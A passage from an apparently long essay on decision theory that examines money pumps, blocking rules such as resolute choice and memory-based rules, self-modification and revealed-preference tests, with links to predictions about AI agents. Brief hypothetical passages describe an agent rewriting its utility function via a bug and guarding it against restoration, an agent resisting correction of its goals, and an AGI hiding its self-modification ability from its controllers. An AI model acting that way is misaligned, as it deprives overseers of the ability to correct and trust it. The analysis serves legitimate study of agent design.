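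### Losses without an exploiter

The tenant with cyclic preferences over three flats can lose money even if nobody sets out to exploit him. Suppose that each year one of the two flats he isn't renting becomes vacant, and each is equally likely to be the one. He prefers exactly one of them to his own, so he moves every two years on average. After about six years he is back in his original flat and has paid for three moves.

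The tenant can't use foresight as easily here, because he doesn't know which flat will become vacant next and can only estimate the chances. But no adversary is choosing the vacancies to exploit his weaknesses. Bales concludes that losses of this kind justify only a limited immunity, covering the inconsistencies that ordinary events are likely to expose.

Some losses are missed gains. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, describes how foresight can lead an agent with cyclic preferences to defeat its own purposes. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz retell it, the agent holds A and can swap it for B, then B for C, then C for A with a bonus. Refusing any swap ends the series. The agent prefers C to A even with the bonus, so it would refuse the last swap. It prefers B to C, so it would stop at B, and it prefers A to B, so it keeps A and misses the bonus. The agent pays nothing,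 so it would not find this loss if it looked only for unexplained payments.

### Competition between traders

Omohundro expected adversaries in markets to push agents towards rationality. But in *Safety in Markets*, the economists Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove that in a competitive equilibrium, where prices balance supply and demand and no single trader can set them, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, even though a monopolist could exploit the same consumers.

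If swapping B for A costs a trader nothing, the fee of 1 in the simple pump is pure profit. A rival trader can therefore win the business by charging 0.50, and the original trader can respond by charging 0.25. This continues until the fee disappears, and the agent can then go round its cycle as often as it likes without getting poorer.

The theorem covers consumers whose preferences are time-separable, which roughly means they value a stretch of time by adding up separate values for each period. Their preferences can still be inconsistent over time, so someone might plan to save next month and then prefer to spend when next month arrives. They can also hold any beliefs about their own future behaviour, including false ones. But inconsistency over time differs from a cycle over A, B and C at a single moment, so the theorem doesn't establish that competition protects every agent that violates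 the axioms.

Trading costs weaken the protection. In *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the work, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that such losses are impossible only if trades are free. When trades have a cost, the losses are plausible only if agents misjudge their own future behaviour. Competition can remove a trader's profit but not the real cost of a trade, so the tenant still has to pay for the van however many removal firms compete for his business.

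Laibson and Yariv also found that consumers with non-standard preferences end up with qualitatively different outcomes in equilibrium from consistent consumers, even though nobody suffers a sure loss. Where competition works as the theorem describes, it removes the losses that were supposed to push these consumers towards consistency, so their preferences can stay as they are.

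## Choice rules that prevent exploitation and leave preferences as they are

An agent can also protect itself by changing how it chooses. The Upfront Money Pump works only if each choice depends solely on the options still ahead, an assumption Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under a blocking rule, the agent also considers a plan it made earlier or a record of what it has given up, so it may refuse an offer it would accept if it considered only the options ahead.

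This doesn't require different preferences. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, links what an agent prefers at some point in a series of decisions to what it would choose if the decision at that point were its only one. Its actual choice may differ because it also considers the rest of the series. An agent can therefore keep preferring C to A and still refuse C.

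### Refusing every trade

The crudest blocking rule is to refuse every trade. An agent that follows it keeps A and 100 in both the simple pump and the Upfront Money Pump, but it would also refuse to swap A for A plus 10.

Sami Petersen, who has worked on AI systems with incomplete preferences, distinguishes being *unexploitable* from being *opportunistic*. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. An agent that refuses every trade is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

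No agent can be opportunistic in every case. Gustafsson describes an endless series of offers, each of which adds money to A. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has gained, but if it accepts every offer, it has to give everything back and pay extra. Wherever it stops, it would have had more by stopping one offer later. Even an agent that satisfies all four axioms faces this problem, so opportunism is a fair test only when the series of offers is finite.

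### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the idea of resolute choice in a 1990 book. He describes it, in a passage that Jaffray quotes, as a "cooperative arrangement" between an agent's present self and its future selves. In the Upfront Money Pump, a resolute agent refuses C at the last offer, although it prefers C to A.

The agent first has to pick a plan, which is awkward when its preferences form a cycle, because whichever result it considers, it prefers another. Gustafsson suggests that the agent reject a result if it prefers another one that also beats everything the rejected result beats. This eliminates A with 99, because the agent prefers A with 100, which beats everything that A with 99 beats. A, B and C with 100 each remain, and the agent can choose one by habit, such as by keeping what it has.

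Resolute choice also helps agents whose preferences don't form a cycle. Jaffray considers an agent who knows nothing about the probabilities and scores each gamble by adding its highest and lowest possible payoffs. Suppose that if it rains tomorrow, the agent can choose between a sure 6 and a gamble that pays 10 on red and 1 on black. If it stays dry, the agent gets nothing. Today, a trader offers to lock the agent into the gamble for a fee of 1.

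| Plan | Rain and red | Rain and black | Dry | Score today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 6 if it rains | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Take the gamble if it rains | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Pay 1 for the lock-in | 9 | 0 | −1 | 8 |

The agent would like to take the gamble without paying. But once it rains, the payoff of 0 for a dry day no longer counts. The sure 6 then scores 12 and the gamble scores 11, so the agent would take the 6. An agent with foresight expects this and pays for the lock-in, which leaves it 1 worse off in every case than taking the gamble without paying. A resolute agent refuses the lock-in and takes the gamble if it rains.

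Jaffray proposes a procedure for choosing such plans. The agent lists only plans that no other plan is sure to beat, which removes the lock-in. It then works backward from the last choices. At each one, it vetoes any plan that falls short of the best remaining plan by more than it is willing to give up. At the first choice, it picks the best of the plans that are left. If this agent is willing to give up 1 point, it does not veto the gamble. If it will give up only half a point, it vetoes the gamble and is left with the sure 6. It avoids the fee either way. In other decision problems, the agent may veto every plan, in which case the procedure fails.

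Many more agents could need a choice rule like this. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that under quite general conditions an agent that dislikes unknown odds is open to a money pump. Suppose the agent would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on drawing a red ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls, and would also rather bet on tails than on drawing black. It is about to learn whether the results match (heads and red, or tails and black).

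If the coin and the color match, heads pays exactly when red does and tails exactly when black does, so the agent will no longer prefer either coin bet to its matching color bet. If they don't match, red pays exactly when tails does, and black exactly when heads does. If the agent then likes tails at least as much as heads, it will like red at least as much as heads. If it instead prefers heads to tails, it will prefer black to tails. So there is always one coin bet that the agent now prefers to a color bet and knows it will stop preferring, whether or not the two match. Elga and Gustafsson build their money pump on this predictable reversal. A resolute agent would stick with the coin bet it wanted at the start.

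Jaffray doesn't assume that people can do this. He cites Karni and Safra, who treat the agent's selves as players in a game, each looking after its own interests, so the agent ends up choosing by foresight again. He replies that parts of the same mind can't hide their intentions from each other, which makes cooperation easier. But he accepts that a later self has no obvious reason to care about options it can no longer reach.

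### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson finds six accounts of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. On the most direct account, the agent follows its plan even when it prefers not to. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational because an agent's preferences should already include everything it cares about. A defender might reply that following the plan is better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but at the last offer the agent is choosing between A and C, and it prefers C.

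On another account, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so it no longer prefers B or C to A. This would stop the pump, but Gustafsson argues that it supports the money-pump argument, because the agent can escape only by abandoning its original preferences. The change is also a repair, at least temporarily, rather than a blocking rule.

The agent might instead make itself unable to break the plan. Gustafsson doubts that deciding to do something takes away the ability to do otherwise. If the agent can bind itself in some other way, that is an extra option that the original money pump didn't include, and it may cost money. If binding itself costs 2, the agent does better to pay the trader 1.

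Other accounts appeal to a wish to keep to plans or to avoid being exploited. Some philosophers treat this wish as a second-order preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to act on. Gustafsson replies that it belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences, since those cover everything the agent cares about. He also argues that caring about keeping to plans or avoiding exploitation for its own sake is irrational. If an agent holding B refuses to buy A because it could once have kept A for free, it is letting a sunk cost affect its choice.

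The sunk-cost objection is less convincing when the trader will come back. Suppose the agent has B and 100 and expects ten rounds in all. If it buys A now and carries on as before, it will finish with A and 90. It does better to refuse now and keep B and 100, unless it would pay more than 10 to have A instead of B.

Keeping to plans can also be useful to an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver will rescue a hitchhiker from the desert only if he believes the hitchhiker will pay him in town. Once they reach town, the hitchhiker would rather keep the money. A hitchhiker who reliably keeps to plans gets the lift because the driver can expect to be paid.

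Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but argues that rationality applies to actions one at a time and so doesn't require resoluteness. This objection matters less for Omohundro's prediction than for whether cyclic preferences are rational, because an agent can use a method that rationality doesn't require. But Gustafsson's objections still raise the practical question of what would make the agent refuse C at the last offer, when it wants C.

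### Remembering what it turned down

Under Elliott Thornley's rule, an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything it likes less than that option. The agent has to remember the options it turned down, but it doesn't need a plan. Thornley proposed the rule for agents with incomplete preferences. He hopes such preferences could make AI systems willing to let people shut them down.

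Suppose the agent that can't compare an apple with an orange has swapped its apple for an orange. The rule stops it from paying 1 to get the apple back, because it would then have the same apple it started with and be 1 poorer, which it likes less than where it began. Keeping the orange doesn't mean giving up anything it would rather have, since it has no preference between the orange and the apple minus the fee.

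Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee both the offers and its own choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule excludes Y because Y is worse than X. This goes against the agent's preferences only if it prefers Y to Z, in which case Z is also worse than X, by transitivity. But an agent that foresaw that both remaining options were worse than X wouldn't have turned X down.

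Thornley's rule also stops Gustafsson's four-offer pump, in which a cautious agent pays because it might otherwise end up with an orange and a fee. An agent that follows the rule can be sure that won't happen, because it would never accept an orange with a fee after refusing a free orange.

On the last account of resolute choice that Gustafsson rejects, which is similar, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He objects that, once the free orange is gone, it is hard to see why taking the orange with a fee would be irrational. Perhaps it wouldn't be, but the agent only needs to be able to refuse, and refusing doesn't go against its preferences.

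Cyclic preferences are harder to handle because Thornley's proof assumes transitivity. A narrow version of the rule would forbid the agent only from taking back something it had given up if it would end up with less money than before. In the simple pump, the agent would then refuse to buy A back and stop at B with 100.

Thornley's full rule stops the agent sooner. After trading A for C, the agent refuses B because it gave up A, which it prefers to B. It stops at C with 100. This is a better result for the agent because it prefers C to A and A to B.

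The narrow rule fails in the Upfront Money Pump because the trader asks for the fee before the agent has given anything up, so an agent with foresight still pays. Under the full rule, an agent that refuses to pay can't then take B, because it prefers A with 99 to B. After refusing B, it can't take C, because it prefers B to C. It knows that it will keep A for free, so it has no reason to pay. But at the last offer it has to refuse C even though it prefers C to A, so Gustafsson's objection to acting against one's preferences applies here too.

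The full rule can also leave an agent that has cyclic preferences with no permitted choice. Suppose Rabinowicz's persistent trader offers B again after the agent has swapped A for C and refused B once. The agent can't take B, because it gave up A, and it can't keep C, because it turned down B. It needs a default for these cases, such as keeping what it has.

The narrow rule needs very little memory. For each holding, the agent stores the largest amount of money it had when it gave that holding up. In the simple pump, this comes to at most three numbers, however many rounds there are. The full rule needs a list of everything the agent has turned down or given up. This list grows by one entry with each offer, so the hundredth offer could require 99 comparisons. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it can delete any entry that it likes less than another entry, since the better one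 excludes everything that the worse one does. It can't safely do this if its preferences form a cycle.

### Petersen's rule

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, combines memory with planning. At each choice, the agent does the following:

1. It lists the plans it can still follow and removes any that it likes less than another.
2. It removes any plan that it ranks exactly equal to one it has already removed, and repeats this until there are no more to remove.
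3. It removes any remaining plan that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier choice.
4. It follows any of the plans that are left.

In the apple example, the possible results are the apple, the orange, and the apple with a fee of 1. The agent removes the apple with a fee, because it prefers the free apple. If it then takes the orange, the apple with a fee survives the first two steps, because the agent can't compare it with the orange. The third step removes it, because the free apple was available at the start and the agent prefers it.

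Without the third step, the agent would still be unexploitable, because its preferences would never force it to pay for the apple. But it wouldn't be opportunistic, because it might pay anyway. Petersen proves that an agent following the whole rule can change its mind about what lies ahead as often as it likes without choosing a plan that its earlier self would have rejected. If the agent has foresight, this also holds when it is uncertain about what will happen.

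The rule requires that the agent's preferences contain no loop in which the agent finds each option at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. The A, B, C cycle is such a loop, and the coffee drinker's preferences form another. An agent with the A, B, C cycle would remove every plan in the first step. Petersen's rule therefore protects many agents that violate Completeness, but not the agent in the standard money pump.

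| Rule followed by an agent with the A, B, C cycle | Simple pump, judging each offer alone | Upfront Money Pump, with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| No blocking rule | A and 99 after one round | A and 99 |
| Refuse every trade | A and 100 | A and 100 |
| Resolute plan to keep A | A and 100 | A and 100 |
| Narrow memory rule | B and 100 | A and 99 |
| Full memory rule | C and 100 | A and 100 |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | No acceptable plan | No acceptable plan |

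### Cubitt and Sugden's result

In 2001, the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement of maximal opportunism. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

Suppose an agent considers every outcome it could reach and rules out any that gives it the same good as another but less money. It then picks from the rest by habit and sticks to its choice. It might pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. This agent never wastes money or passes up free money, but no ranking of A, B and C fits its choices.

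Cubitt and Sugden presented two further conditions that, combined with maximal opportunism, do lead to consistency. An agent that meets all three conditions chooses according to a complete and transitive ranking. It also satisfies the sure-thing principle, a relative of Independence under which an agent ignores any circumstances in which its options have the same result.

The extra conditions matter for Omohundro's inference because he expects agents to become consistent in order to stop losing resources, and an agent can stop the losses while remaining inconsistent. Gustafsson's arguments assume Decision-Tree Separability as well as a wish to avoid losses, but an agent that can remember its past choices has no obvious reason to choose as if it couldn't.

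### Unknown offers, lost records and disguised losses

Resolute choice and Petersen's rule are harder to use when the agent doesn't know which offers are coming, because it can't list all its possible plans. The memory rules, however, depend only on past offers. For example, the tenant with cyclic preferences over three flats may not be able to predict the next vacancy. If he starts in A and never pays to return to a flat he has left, he moves at most twice, but he ends up in B, which he likes less than A. Under the full rule, he moves once, to C, and stays there.

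But the rule can leave the tenant homeless if circumstances change. Suppose C burns down and only B is vacant. The rule forbids him from taking B because he likes it less than A, which he gave up. The rule needs an exception for cases where no permitted option is available.

Memory rules also fail if the agent loses its records. If it forgets that it had A, it will pay 1 to get A back, and the trader can collect another fee each time it forgets. A company can have this problem without forgetting anything. Suppose one branch swaps A for C, another swaps C for B, and a third pays to swap B for A. The company has paid to get back something it gave up, even though no single branch has done so. To prevent this, the branches need a shared record.

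A blocking rule that used no memory would have to refuse the same trade every time. For example, the agent could always refuse to pay for A when it has B. It would still trade A for C and C for B, and then stop. An agent that had repaired its preferences, so that it preferred B to C and both to A, would make the same trades in this pump.

A trader could also disguise the loss. Suppose the tenant's old landlord renames flat A and offers it back at the same rent, but with a year less on the lease. The narrow rule wouldn't stop the tenant from accepting, because the flat seems new and costs no more. The full rule would stop him if he could tell that he likes the new offer less than the flat he gave up. But if he is too quick to treat two things as the same, he might refuse to go back to a flat that the landlord has since renovated. To use either rule, he needs a way to decide which differences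 matter to him.

### Acting as if it were consistent

Critics argue that these rules make an agent consistent in practice, because once it has chosen a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about AI alignment, argue that agents with incomplete preferences would have reason to complete them.

Petersen replies that choosing something doesn't always mean preferring it. He gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

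Suppose an agent likes coins but can't compare apples with oranges. It first chooses between an apple alone and an orange with a coin, and then between an orange alone and an apple with a coin. Petersen's rule allows it to end up with two apples and a coin, two oranges and a coin, or one of each fruit and two coins. It can't end up with one of each fruit and no coins, because it could have had the same fruit with two coins.

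If the agent values each item separately, no complete ranking allows all three results. The agent would be willing to take either option in the first choice only if it ranked an apple equal to an orange with a coin. It would then prefer an apple to a plain orange, so it would never choose the plain orange over the apple with a coin. But the critics are right that a complete ranking can explain any one of these results. For example, an observer who saw the agent take two oranges could reasonably conclude that it preferred oranges.

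The critics have a stronger case when new options appear unexpectedly. Suppose the agent takes an orange instead of an apple plus a coin, then learns that it can swap the orange for the apple alone. It will refuse, because it could have had the apple and the coin. It now acts as though it prefers the orange to the apple, although it can't compare them.

Petersen proves a limit to this effect for agents with transitive preferences. Suppose the options fall into groups such that the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. However many new options appear, each group will still contain at least one option that the agent is free to choose.

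An agent with the A, B, C cycle can also look consistent when it follows the full memory rule. If it starts with A, it trades for C and then refuses B. If it starts with B, it trades for A and then refuses C. If it starts with C, it trades for B and then refuses A. An observer who saw only one of these histories could explain it with a utility function, but would need a different function for each starting point.

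## Whether an inconsistent agent would approve of its own repair

An agent deciding whether to rewrite its preferences could judge the result by the preferences it has now or by the ones it would have afterwards. Omohundro's prediction relies on present preferences, because he counts something as a loss only if the system, judging by its own preferences, gets no benefit from it. But when an agent has the A, B, C cycle, its present preferences conflict about which repair to make.

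### Choosing which link to break

Suppose the agent has A and 100 and expects one round of the simple pump, in which a trader offers C, then B, then A for a fee of 1. It can break the cycle at any of the three links, and it judges each offer as if no other would follow.

| Change to preferences | Result of the round | Compared with no repair, by present preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and 99 | |
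| Prefer A to C | A and 100 | Better |
| Prefer C to B | C and 100 | Better |
| Prefer B to A | B and 100 | Worse |

The last repair is worse than doing nothing because the agent would rather have A with 99 than B with 100. That may change if the pump runs for ten rounds, leaving an unrepaired agent with A with 90.

The agent also has to choose between the repairs, and its preferences among them form the same cycle. It would rather end up with C than A, with A than B, and with B than C, so whichever repair it plans, it prefers another. If someone else controlled the rewriting, they could charge the agent a fee each time it changed its mind about which repair to make.

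The agent could get out of this by giving up its weakest preference. If it would pay 5 to have A instead of B, 4 to have B instead of C, and only 2 to have C instead of A, it might come to prefer A to C. This seems sensible, but the rule doesn't follow from the three preferences. It is also harder to apply to an agent with many overlapping cycles, because finding the smallest repair is then a difficult problem.

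### A successor that pays for the worse option

Bales considers an AI system that can change the algorithms or data used to train its successor. The system has the A, B, C cycle, and it could make the successor consistent by having it prefer A to C. If the successor had C and 100, it would pay 1 to get A. The original system prefers C to A even when it would have the same amount of money either way, so it would see the successor as paying to make things worse. The successor would also refuse a free trade of A for C, which the original would see as a missed opportunity.

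Bales assumes that the system cares about outcomes whoever brings them about. A system that cared only about its own possessions might not mind what a separate successor did with its own money. The assumption is easier to satisfy when an agent rewrites itself, because the same agent later pays for A and so only has to care about its own future.

This loss has to be compared with what the repair saves. Suppose the successor will go through one full round of the pump and, on another occasion, will have C and be offered A for a fee of 1. Without the repair, it loses 1 in the round and turns down the separate offer. With the repair, it saves that 1 but accepts the offer, paying 1 and giving up C for A. If the original agent values C at 2 more than A, then by its preferences the repair saves 1 and loses 3.

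If full rounds were much more common than separate offers, the repair would be worth making. Bales concludes only that making a successor consistent isn't straightforwardly beneficial, which seems right. A blocking rule could stop the losses without removing the preference for C over A. Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences* that the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou defends disorderly preferences in this way, by accepting that rational agents must sometimes choose against what they prefer.

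### Repairing goals and protecting them

Omohundro claims that agents will protect their goals from change, which seems to count against repairing any preference in the cycle. He also predicts that agents will repair inconsistent preferences. One way to reconcile the two claims is to apply the first only to consistent agents, which have a utility function to protect and nothing to repair. An agent with cyclic preferences has no utility function, so it might repair its preferences first and protect them afterwards.

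But an agent with cyclic preferences already has the same reason to protect them, although a large enough saving could outweigh that reason. The two claims conflict only if we take either to hold without exception, and Omohundro did allow exceptions to goal protection.

### When an agent changes its own utility function

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, built a mathematical model to test when the argument for goal protection works. At each step, the agent acts on the world and can also replace its utility function or its policy, which is its complete rule for choosing actions. It receives utility between 0 and 1 at each step and values later utility less, multiplying it by a discount factor g for every step of delay. Its total discounted utility is at most 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), which is 10 if g is 0.9.

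One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets utility from winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives 1. Whether it makes the replacement depends on how it evaluates the future.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. Exploiting the bug would give it the highest possible score no matter how badly it played, so it makes the change. After that, it may care only about preventing anyone from restoring the old function.

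An *ignorant* agent evaluates the future with its present utility function but assumes that it will keep choosing as it does now. It is therefore indifferent between changing itself and staying the same, and it might change itself by accident. It could even damage its own circuits without expecting this to affect its choices.

A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how a changed version of itself would behave. It sees that the changed version would stop trying to win, so it leaves the function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best policy available, any change it makes will be harmless by the standard of its original utility function. It could still rewrite its code to run faster, for example.

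The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change would do. The result also isn't always what a designer would want, since a realistic agent would resist having a badly chosen utility function corrected. If its designers had meant its utility function to improve as it learned, the agent might turn itself into one that didn't learn.

All three agents begin with a utility function, so the theorems don't cover an agent with cyclic preferences, but the distinction between judging by present and by future preferences is still useful. An agent that judged a repair by its future preferences could approve of any of the three repairs, because each would leave it with an option it liked best. It would be just as pleased to become an agent that loved whatever it already had, which would take less work. Judging by future preferences therefore doesn't favour repair in particular. If the agent used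 its present preferences instead, it would again face the problem of choosing between repairs.

### Small errors in choosing changes

The realistic agent also has to choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extended the model to agents that make mistakes. They assume that the agent's behaviour, judged from the first step, falls short of the best possible total by at most a small amount e. This limit applies to the sum of all future losses, with later ones discounted, rather than to each choice.

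They then ask how much worse off the agent could be from step t onwards than if it went back to its original policy. The expected loss, valued as of step t, is at most the smaller of these two quantities:

e / g^(t−1) and 1 / (1 − g)

The first quantity follows from the discounting. A loss of size d at step t counts as only g^(t−1) × d at the first step. Since that can't be more than e, d can't be more than e / g^(t−1). The second quantity is simply everything the agent could still gain. With e = 0.01 and g = 0.9, the limits are:

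| Step | Largest possible expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.08 |
| 41 | 0.68 |
| 61 | 5.6 |
| 67 and later | 10 |

All the utility from step 67 onwards, discounted to the first step, is worth at most 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, which is slightly less than 0.01. An agent could therefore switch to a useless policy at step 67 and still be within 0.01 of the best total.

This is a worst-case bound, so it describes what could still happen when e is small. Tětek and colleagues construct a case that comes within a factor of g of the bound, so nobody could prove a much better guarantee from the same assumptions. But they say that not every such agent will do this badly. The bound gives no probability of serious deterioration, and an agent whose errors were usually harmless might never come near the worst case.

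The loss is also large only for someone who cares about step 67 for its own sake. It is still no more than 0.01 by the agent's own discounted standard at the start. But the loss could matter a lot to a designer who used discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

Other imperfections don't cause losses that grow in this way. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 0.2 in the same example, no matter how late we measure the loss. Its later selves still make the best choices according to a utility function that is nearly right.

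An agent with inconsistent preferences might well make mistakes when it changes them, so this result gives it a reason to be careful about repair. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, this knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent could make the same kind of error when thinking about its errors.

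### Preferences that change as time passes

Repair looks more attractive when an agent disagrees with its future self. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that divides the value of a payment by 1 plus the number of days it has to wait. On Tuesday, it will choose between receiving 16 immediately and 30 on Wednesday.

| When the agent judges | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday |
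|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 ÷ 2 = 8 | 30 ÷ 3 = 10 |
| Tuesday | 16 | 30 ÷ 2 = 15 |

On Monday the agent wants to wait for the 30, but on Tuesday it will take the 16. A trader could exploit this if the agent didn't foresee its change of mind. Suppose the agent starts with a right to the 16. It would pay 0.50 on Monday to swap it for a right to the 30, then pay another 0.50 on Tuesday to swap back.

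Miller and Yampolskiy propose that the agent rewrite its utility function on Monday so that it also adds the number of days since the rewrite to each divisor. On Tuesday, it would then divide the 16 by 2 and the 30 by 3, just as it did on Monday, and it would wait for the 30.

The agent approves of this repair by its present standard, because the change makes its later selves act on its present preferences. Repairing its preferences is therefore the same as protecting its goals. Miller and Yampolskiy base the proposal on Omohundro's exceptions to goal protection, in which an agent changes itself to influence how others treat it. They regard the agent's future selves as further agents whose behaviour it wants to influence.

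The repair the agent chooses depends on when it makes the change. If it waited until Tuesday, it would take the 16 and make Tuesday's way of discounting permanent instead. But at any given moment it knows which preferences it wants to keep, unlike an agent with the A, B, C cycle, whose preferences conflict at a single moment. Time-inconsistent preferences can be complete and transitive on each day, so even an agent that satisfies those two axioms can need this repair.

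Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why the agent might still leave itself unchanged, at least at first:

- Its designers may have prevented it from changing its utility function.
- It may dislike such changes, or be unable to remove a conflict between two goals without giving up one of them.
- It may have another way to control its future self, such as withholding information so that the later self defers to the earlier decision.
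- It may want to hide its ability to modify itself from the people who control it.
- It may have more urgent things to do.
- It may expect to travel near a black hole or close to the speed of light, where elapsed time is not the same for every observer and "days since the rewrite" is harder to define.

Access to credit could also make the repair unnecessary for choices about money. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent that can borrow and lend at a given interest rate will discount money consistently. If the rate were 10% a day, the agent could choose the 30 and borrow about 27 against it on Tuesday, which is better than taking the 16 even if the agent wants to spend everything immediately.

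They knew of no earlier model of an agent that could pay to make its preferences consistent over time, and they don't give a full one. Their example shows that an agent can have a reason to repair this kind of inconsistency, but not how often that reason would outweigh the alternatives.

### Filling gaps in incomplete preferences

An agent with incomplete preferences may also be able to repair them by adding the missing preferences without giving up any it already has. Wentworth and Lorell claim in *Why Not Subagents?* that such an agent can better satisfy its original preferences by completing them.

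They treat the agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, John and David share a pizza and value three of the toppings as follows:

| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee does too. But it has no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings, because John and David disagree about those comparisons.

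Suppose that half the time John and David have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second, so they keep what they have, which is worth 2 to David and 1.5 to John on average. If each agrees to allow the trade he would have vetoed, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and the averages rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

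The agreement can leave David worse off. If the second situation is three times as common as the first, his average falls from 2.5 to 2.25, because he too often gives up anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the agreement random. John always gives up his veto, but David has only a one-in-three chance of giving up his, decided by a draw when they sign. They then have anchovy 75% of the time, as they would without the agreement, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 25%. David's average rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

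Wentworth and Lorell argue that this method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare either of them with a third. They infer that agents will tend to keep completing their preferences until a utility function fits them. However, that function only ranks outcomes. The agent's preferences over lotteries may still violate Independence or Continuity, so the repaired agent might not maximise expected utility.

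Thornley replies that the gain depends on the veto rule, which makes the committee refuse every trade between options it can't compare. An agent with foresight could follow a different rule. If it had mushroom and expected to be able to trade first for anchovy and then for pepperoni, it could accept both trades and leave its preferences incomplete. An agent without foresight would miss out on the pepperoni, but it wouldn't know it had missed anything, so the loss would give it no reason to change.

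Wentworth answers that an agent can think ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley responds that the agent can then treat each plan as a lottery and avoid any plan it likes less than another. In the half-and-half example, an agent that planned before knowing which offer it would get could see that accepting both trades was better than refusing both, and so rule out refusing both without deciding whether it preferred anchovy to mushroom. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen likewise rejects the claim that incomplete preferences lead agents to follow strategies that are worse by their own standards.

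Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their committee is oddly short-sighted, since John and David think ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they trade. They suggest that this combination fits cases where a designer, evolution or a training process sets an agent's preferences in advance. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences for this reason. But this is a version of the development pressure Bales describes, which doesn't require the agent to approve of the change.

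Thornley also concedes that goal protection gives an agent no clear reason to keep the gaps in its preferences. If the agent that can't compare an apple with an orange came to prefer the orange, it would choose the orange, and its old preferences wouldn't count against that choice. So it might have no reason to complete its preferences or to resist if someone else completed them.

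## How an agent could find inconsistencies in its record of choices

An agent has to find an inconsistency before it can consider a repair. It can look in its choice record, the stored list of the offers it received and what it took. Economists have a similar task when they study shoppers, because they can observe purchases and prices but not preferences. Their method, called revealed preference, goes back to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson.

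### What purchases reveal

Suppose a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more. If the shopper is maximising a utility function, the bundle they bought must be at least as good for them as the other. If the other bundle would have cost less, the one they bought must be strictly better, because they paid more for it.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions between these comparisons. If a chain of purchases reveals that X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then no purchase may reveal that Z is strictly better than X. The same goes for longer chains. A cycle of bundles that all cost the same doesn't violate GARP, since the shopper could be indifferent between them.

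Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give an example with two goods, which we can call apples and loaves:

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Shopper buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 loaves | $5 | $4 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 loaf | $5 | $4 |

Each week the shopper pays an extra $1 to avoid the bundle they choose in the other week, which violates GARP. A trader who knew this could sell the shopper the first bundle in week 1 and buy the second, then do the reverse in week 2, ending up with the same stock and $2 more.

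The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is the only test a finite record of purchases has to pass. As Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, state the theorem, a record satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function makes every purchase the best one the shopper could afford. This is equivalent to being able to give each purchase t a utility level φₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra dollar, so that for every pair of purchases s and t:

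φₛ ≤ φₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − amount spent at t)

For the apples and loaves, the amount in brackets is 4 − 5 = −1 both times. The first week's prices therefore require φ₂ to be less than φ₁, and the second week's require φ₁ to be less than φ₂, so no numbers can satisfy both.

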